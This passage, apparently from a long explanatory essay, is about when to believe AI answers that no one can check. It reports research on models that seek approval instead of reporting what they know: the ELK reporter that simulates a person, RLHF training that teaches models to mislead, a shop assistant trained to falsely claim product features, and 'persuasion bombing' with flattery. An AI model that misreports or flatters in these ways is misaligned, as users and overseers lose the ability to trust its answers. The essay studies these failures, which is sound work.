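| How will the senators vote? | Which senators have made deals with each other? |
| What is on my computer screen? | Has someone hacked my computer? |
| What is the company's market price? | What are its patents and other ideas really worth? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does a part have damage that is hard to see? |
| What does the news show from 5,000 miles away? | What is happening there? |
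| Is this argument convincing? | Is it correct? |
| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |

Accuracy in predicting next year depends on transfer from predicting tomorrow. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow is to simulate the physical world accurately, the same simulation might also work for next year. Christiano called this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether it would make long-range predictions accessible.

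Transfer seems less likely for Alice's thoughts. Suppose a system predicts what Alice will say by tracking her moods, plans and suspicions. It knows what she is thinking in the sense that its predictions depend on that information. But training has rewarded it only for predicting her words. To describe her thoughts, it would also have to translate its internal model of Alice into language that people understand, which its training has not required. People have a milder version of this problem when they can tell that a friend is upset but cannot say how they know.

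### Two policies with the same marks

Trainers might try to solve this by asking the system about Alice's thoughts and marking its answers. They could reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they cannot. Christiano's concern was that two different policies, or rules for choosing answers, would do well in this training:

- The **honest policy** reports what the system's own model of the world implies.
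- The **approval-seeking policy** replaces each question with another one: "Which answer will my trainers mark most highly?"

Let S(q, a) be the marks that trainers give to answer a on question q. The approval-seeking policy chooses whichever answer has the highest marks. If the system can predict the marks perfectly, then for every question

S(q, approval-seeking answer) ≥ S(q, honest answer)

The honest policy can therefore score as well as the approval-seeking policy but never better. When trainers can check an answer, the true answer gets the highest marks, so both policies give it. When trainers cannot check, the marks can depend only on how good an answer looks. The honest policy then gets full marks if the truth looks as good as any alternative, and lower marks if the truth sounds odd.

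A record of right answers is therefore strong evidence of what a system can work out, but no evidence of which policy it follows or what it will say when nobody can check. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is honest in this sense and a 30% chance that it seeks approval, then watches it answer 1,000 checkable questions correctly. Either policy would have produced the same answers, so the observer should still think there is a 70% chance that the system is honest.

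This argument holds only if the system understands its trainers well. A weaker system might misjudge what they will approve of and score lower, so the honest policy could do better in its training. That advantage would shrink as systems became more capable.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if a thief took the diamond and made the camera keep showing it.

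To predict that video correctly, the system must have taken the tampering into account, so the owners want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer that question, using break-ins simple enough for people to understand fully. The reporter could learn to translate the system's information about the diamond into an answer, or it could learn to simulate a person by predicting what someone watching the video would believe.

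| What happens | What people can see | Answer from a reporter that translates | Answer from a reporter that simulates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An obviously fake picture | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A skilled thief takes it | A perfect picture of the diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

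The two reporters give different answers only when a skilled thief deceives the camera, and the owners cannot train on such cases because they do not know the right answer. If such a case got into the training set by accident, they would label it "It is there", which would reward the reporter that simulates a person.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translating reporter, such as penalizing unnecessary computation or answers that are inconsistent across situations, and described how each could fail. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method with a plausible counterexample, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that these methods would usually fail. They also thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would teach a system to answer harder ones honestly.

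### What training on approval does

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that this model scores highly. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in these comparisons that predicts when the learned scores will favour agreement over correctness.

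The best-known experiment on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes false answers more convincing is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes. After the model was trained, people approved more of its answers, but hardly any more of them were correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 on programming.

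In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. They found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers had not seen the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not tell whether it was correct. When they fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result suggests that training may well favour correct answers when the model has the information it needs and the scorer can recognize a correct answer.

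In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can keep the right information but stop reporting it. In a simulated shop where an AI assistant could see product details but customers could see only prices, they trained the assistant to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 12% of cases before this training and 68% after. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 21% to 85%.

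Liang and colleagues also estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. These estimated beliefs changed much less than its claims to customers. They concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The model was small and is now old, and few developers would deliberately train a shop assistant this way. Still, the experiment shows that a system can contain accurate information and give inaccurate answers.

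### Reasons to expect plain reporting

Many AI researchers are more optimistic. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he has talked to expect to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly. One reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "answer as well as you can" seems a simpler rule than "work out what your trainers believe and tell them that." The same tendency might also help explain why strong models trained by weak teachers avoid some of their teachers' mistakes.

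Which policy is simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. The approval-seeking policy may need fewer instructions, because a system that already predicts people well only has to ask what people would approve of instead of what is true, while the honest policy needs a way to translate the system's knowledge into words. But the approval-seeking policy may need more computation for each answer, since the system may have to work out what is true and then what to say. Nobody knows which kind of simplicity matters more in training.

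*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) argues that the type of mistake also matters, because a model is more likely to learn consistent mistakes than scattered ones, as with errors in training text. If trainers regularly reward agreement, the model will probably learn to agree with the user, since that is a simple rule that earns high marks.

The researchers tested a possible remedy on one-digit addition. A model had to say whether a user's answer was correct, and training often rewarded it for accepting wrong answers. In one version, each training example also described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then told this model that a strict evaluator would judge it, which had never happened in training. It accepted 22% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The remedy worked in only six of nine runs,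 and the sums were trivial. Still, the result suggests that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on who it is told will judge its answers.

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for analysing decisions, argues that the difficulty of verifying answers in some subjects won't permanently hold AI back. AI systems have improved even at the many aspects of programming that are hard to check automatically. People also find ways to judge human strategists and commentators whose claims can't be verified quickly, for example by their forecasts. When a reader objected that an AI system's strategic advice would be hard to test, Gooen agreed but replied that people should arguably be just as suspicious of most human advisers.

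Gooen's examples are stronger evidence for the premise that abilities carry over than for the premise that systems report honestly. Programming may also be an unusually favourable case, because badly organized code eventually causes trouble for whoever has to change it, so developers later find out whether a system's judgement was good. A wrong answer about why a government went to war a century ago causes no similar trouble that would reveal the mistake.

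### Experiments that hide the answers

Researchers can imitate a question that nobody can answer by hiding the answers until the end. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this to find out whether a model could learn to answer accurately without any human labels:

1. They took a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it a set of claims without saying which were true.
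2. They labelled a few claims true or false at random, typically eight.
3. A program added and revised labels one at a time, looking for a set that fitted together well.
4. They trained the model on the resulting labels.
5. They then used the real answers to measure its accuracy.

The program measured how well a set of labels fitted together with the score

U = α × P − I

P is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true. The number α sets the relative weight of P and I.

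This worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the model scored 91%, compared with 92% for one trained on the correct answers. On school mathematics, the scores were 77% and 78%. The researchers also tested whether people and the model could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time without any labels, about the same as with correct ones. The researchers could confirm that the model had surpassed people without learning from their judgements because the bloggers had stated their gender.

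However, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that methods like this are only partly unsupervised if one counts all of a model's training, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of text. The method can bring out an idea the model already has, but it cannot identify which idea the researchers want. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

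That limitation matters more when the model can pick up another idea more easily than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, and others that use labels only for easy questions. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually lowered it by less than five.

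The methods failed more seriously on political statements. When the researchers asked whether statements from PolitiFact were factually correct, nearly every method still sorted them mainly by whether they leaned left or right. The labels may have been consistent with one another, but they didn't show which statements were accurate. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics.

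Canavan and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a simple detector to recognize true statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger of two models and 67% with the smaller, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on easy questions can therefore carry over to very different ones, but it may not, and in real use nobody would have the answers needed to check. Both models are now old and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so current systems might do better.

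### Sealing answers now and checking them later

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on questions that have the same difficulties as the ones people most want to use them for. Sealed answers would allow a similar test of a finished system:

1. Examiners collect questions that nobody can answer yet but that later evidence might settle. These could concern the contents of unread letters, government files due for release or the results of experiments still under way.
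2. The system answers all of them and gives a probability for each answer. The examiners seal the answers so that nobody can change them.
3. The examiners choose some of the questions at random and pay for the research needed to settle them.
4. They open the sealed answers and score them, along with answers that human specialists gave at the same time.

On questions where the truth differs from what people now find convincing, this test can distinguish a system that answers accurately from one that only answers convincingly. The examiners should choose which answers to check only after the system has answered, because a system that could tell which ones they would check might be accurate on those and merely convincing on the rest.

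Even a small sample is informative. If examiners investigate 20 of 400 hard questions and the system is right on all 20, its accuracy on the 400 is probably above 86%, because a less accurate system would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. This is much better evidence about the other 380 answers than a thousand correct answers about people's birthdays.

The sample of checked answers can never include questions that no later evidence could settle. For example, unread letters might confirm a system's account of why some senators voted to acquit Andrew Johnson, but they could not settle whether the case set a precedent. Trusting the system's answer about the precedent would still require assuming that skill at judging motives carries over to judging precedents.

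## When to believe an answer that cannot be checked

Most people who ask an AI system a question will never test it with sealed answers, but they must still decide how far to believe its answer, even if they disagree with it. Deference means adopting an answer because its source is reliable, not because one has checked it. People defer to doctors, maps and thermometers every day, and whether this is justified depends on the evidence that the source is reliable.

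Suppose a reader and a system disagree about a yes-or-no question. On questions like this one, the reader is right 60% of the time and the system 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the system is right is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the chance that only the reader is right is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Since they disagree, one of these must have happened, so the system is right with probability

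0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 93%

If the system's accuracy is s and the reader's is r, the general formula is

P(system right, given disagreement) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r]

If the system is right only 65% of the time on this class of question, the result falls to 0.26 / 0.47, or about 55%. The reader should still favor the system's answer, but only slightly.

One system could easily be 95% accurate on dates and 65% accurate on the causes of wars, so the track record that matters is the one for the kind of claim being judged. People tend to rely on a broader record. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people generalize from one ability to another. Someone whose friend corrects everyone's grammar will expect that friend to write good sentences too, and people form beliefs about language models in the same way, which can mislead them. For the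 claim that Andrew Johnson's case set a precedent, nobody has measured s, so the reader can only guess it.

The reader's own accuracy also depends on the question. A parent may be right 99% of the time about which illnesses their child has had. If a system that is right 95% of the time disagrees, the formula gives it only a 16% chance of being right.

If the reader makes every error that the system makes, the system is right whenever they disagree. But all of its errors then fall on questions where they agree, so their shared answer is right only 92% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors were independent. Someone who learned a subject from the same books as the system should therefore be less reassured when they agree with it.

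### Judging an expert without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give
2. the agreement of other experts
3. appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
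5. their track records

Novices usually can't verify the premises of an expert's argument, but they may notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks answering every objection can be a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only practice in debating. This is a bigger problem with language models, which can write a polished case for either side in seconds. A reader can judge how much weight to give an argument by also asking for the best case against the answer. If both cases look equally convincing, the reader has learned little from either.

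Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that knowing a human philosopher wrote a text is some evidence that it deserves attention, because experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not notice. The argument depends on experts thinking better than language models, so it would not apply to a system that was better than the experts. But it does explain why good prose was once a useful sign of knowledge and is now a weaker one.

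Arguing with the system is not a reliable test either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other persuasive techniques, a behavior the researchers called "persuasion bombing".

### When several models agree

Goldman's main point about agreement is that the number of experts matters less than their independence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Suppose that X and Y both accept a claim. The odds that it is true are then the original odds multiplied by two ratios:

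P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false)

P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)

The second ratio is 1 for a blind follower. It is also 1 for someone who follows X half the time, if they are as likely to follow X when it is wrong as when it is right.

Suppose two AI models each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If one model accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true rise ninefold. If the models' errors are independent, the second model's acceptance raises the odds ninefold again, so a claim that started at even odds becomes 98.8% likely to be true.

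Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how far real models depart from this. They had 15 open models judge claims from five datasets. The share of false claims that two models both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts alone, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the models' written answers, ρ was about 0.25. With p₁ and p₂ at 10%, two models would both accept 3.25% of false claims, more than three times the 1% expected from independent errors. If their answers to true claims are correlated to the same degree, the second model's acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 2.8.

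Choosing models from different families helped surprisingly little. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple detectors to read judgements from the models' internal activity, pairing different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

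Other studies have found errors that nearly all models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Every model failed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have chosen a right answer to any of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and three Anthropic models all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions. The wrong answers shared by the two companies' models also tended to be ones that each model gave consistently.

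Models can share errors on historical questions too. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four models. The models' tendencies to credit scripts with features the scripts lacked had an average correlation of 0.91. Someone who asked all four about an obscure script could easily mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

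Agreement among models can still be useful if they fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus can be better at choosing between candidate answers than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning, and that the decisive condition is weak correlation between the models' errors.

A consistency check can also test an answer that models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues gave models each claim and its opposite separately (for instance, that 61 is less than 72, and that it is more). If two models accept both, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, because in those cases both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

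The other test is to show the model evidence against its answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three question sets, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a much harder set 79% were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of them. When shown retrieved counter-evidence, the model abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

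A changed answer is much stronger evidence about whether the original was correct than an unchanged one. Suppose that 20% of unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. More than half of the overturned answers were wrong, but 17% of the remaining answers are wrong too, only slightly below the original 20%.

### Credentials, interests and track records

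A medical licence shows that other doctors have judged someone competent. The closest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and regulatory approvals. Because models' abilities are so uneven, a good exam score is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a medical student. The score's reliability also depends on who did the marking. Kim and colleagues found that when a model marks others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

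Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect experts. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of AI advice. But AI developers do have interests. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that they optimize for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

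Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to notice. Every leading AI company wants satisfied users, so comparing their products may not reveal a shared tendency to please. A test like Forum AI's, which used a pair of opposite statements about voter ID laws, is more informative.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence novices have for judging experts. Novices can use them because some answers they can't judge at first become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A driver who can't diagnose a fault can still tell whether the car starts after the repair. Luck rarely explains a long run of such successes, because there are so many wrong repairs to choose from.

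*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that assessing experts in these ways will reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs. AI systems are easier to assess than human experts in one respect, because examiners can ask the same model thousands of old questions, which no human expert would have time to answer. But the resulting record applies only to that version, and its successor may behave differently.

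The Open Data Institute and its collaborators built this kind of record for British public services by checking models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic questions against government guidance. The models were generally accurate, but all of them gave some badly wrong answers. One small model generated the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which could have caused a parent needless expense and worry. Accuracy also fell when the researchers made the models answer more briefly, so a reader who asks for one-sentence answers may find them less accurate than the published average.

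### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

"AI preemptionism" is Lange's term for the view that once a system has a good enough record, its answer should replace the reader's own judgement rather than only count as part of the evidence. The case for it is that compromise makes the reader less accurate. In the opening example, someone who always adopts the system's answer is right 95% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the system is right only 77.5%.

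Lange gives three objections. The system may have missed something the user knows, while its success leads the user to assume it has considered everything. People who get most of their information through AI may be unable to tell when the system has become corrupted, since it may not show the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a bad human authority. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up a set of reasons without getting new ones. This last objection is weaker for systems that explain their answers, though the explanation may not describe how the system reached them.

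Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the answer is a weighty reason to be considered along with the user's own. Users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** The claim is outside the area where people have validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
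- **New evidence:** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Which policy works better depends on how well users recognize these situations. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, including on the one question in ten where a user overrides it. If the user is right on 99% of those questions, overall accuracy rises to 95.4%. If the user feels well informed but is right on only 60% of them, it falls to 91.5%. Overriding a very accurate system can raise accuracy only slightly but can lower it a lot, so the user needs a specific reason to do it, such as a test result the system didn't have.

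The first of Lange's conditions applies to most claims that nobody can check, because nobody can have validated a system directly on them. That is a reason not to defer automatically to a system's answer. But the answer is still some evidence if the system has a good record on similar questions, to the extent that its accuracy transfers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and rejects the view that their accuracy obliges people to rely on them. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a more recent critic, Boisseau, that comparing AI with experts is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They add that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*,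 a thesis on AI testimony, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. It also examines attempts to revise such concepts to fit AI.

Whether a source has intentions matters little when deciding whether to believe a single answer. People rightly believe thermometers, which have none. But a good human expert will say when a question is outside their competence, and can be held responsible for a mistake. If an AI system offers neither safeguard, its users should rely more on evidence about its accuracy.

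### How well people judge AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when to trust a model. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The participants reached 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities reached 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

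Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The participants were not specialists and the models are now old, so a doctor reviewing a current system's diagnosis might do much better.

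The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. UC Irvine (2025) reports that simple changes to the model's explanations could narrow the gap. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence (for example, "I am not sure" when confidence was low), people judged more accurately whether the model's answers were right. People's own answers did not improve, probably because a non-specialist can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

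A model's stated confidence also needs checking. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Questions that people cannot check are often hard, so a claim of 90% confidence is probably least reliable on those questions.

People may also check less as systems improve. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its users respond by checking 20% of its answers instead of 90%. If every check catches any error, the share of answers with an undetected error rises from 1% to 1.6%. Axios raises the same worry and reports a March 2026 paper in which service workers did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Organizations could counter this by assigning someone to check a fixed share of answers,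 however good the system seems.

### Spot checks

A long answer usually contains many claims that a reader can check, even if its conclusion cannot be checked. Checking a random sample of these claims takes much less work than checking them all. If a share e of them is false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims are all true is (1 − e)⁶⁰. At e = 4.9% that chance is about 5%, so finding no errors in 60 claims puts the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n checks without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

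If one of the 60 sampled claims is false, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 8%. If the report contains only 200 claims and the sample has no errors, we can be 95% confident that the report has at most eight false claims. That could still be too many for a legal brief, where one invented case can embarrass a lawyer.

The reader has to choose the claims at random, for instance by numbering them and using a random number generator, because people who choose for themselves tend to pick claims that are easy to look up. Sampling each kind of claim separately is also better, because 60 correct dates are little evidence that an account is right about motives. The reader should also check any claim on which the conclusion depends, even if it isn't in the sample.

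### Advice for different kinds of claim

How far to defer depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If acting on a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, acting is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. The system in the opening example would meet that threshold with its 95% record but not its 65% record.

| Kind of claim | What to ask for | What to check | How far to defer |
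|---|---|---|---|
| Provable, such as a theorem | A formal proof or another certificate | That the formal statement means what was asked, and that trusted software accepts the proof | Hardly any deference is needed with a certificate. Without one, rely on the system's record with similar problems |
| Recorded, such as a date or a quotation | The source and the exact passage | The passage itself, or a random sample if there are many claims | Heavily for well-documented facts, very little for obscure ones without a source |
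| Changing, such as a tax rate | The date and place that the answer applies to | The current official notice, and a second source if the page looks old | Enough for a rough idea, but check again before acting |
| Predictive, such as an election result | A probability, and what would settle the question | The system's scores on questions about equally far ahead | Heavily over a few months if it matches the best forecasters, much less over decades |
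| Historical, such as a motive or a cause | The documents, the rival explanations and what evidence would change the answer | That the documents exist and support each step | Heavily on well-recorded events, moderately on motives, lightly on main causes and on what would have happened otherwise |
| Contested, such as whether an election was fair | Separate answers about facts, definitions and values, with the support for each view | The factual parts, and whether the answer changes when the user hints at a preference | According to its record on the facts. Treat the overall verdict as one informed opinion |
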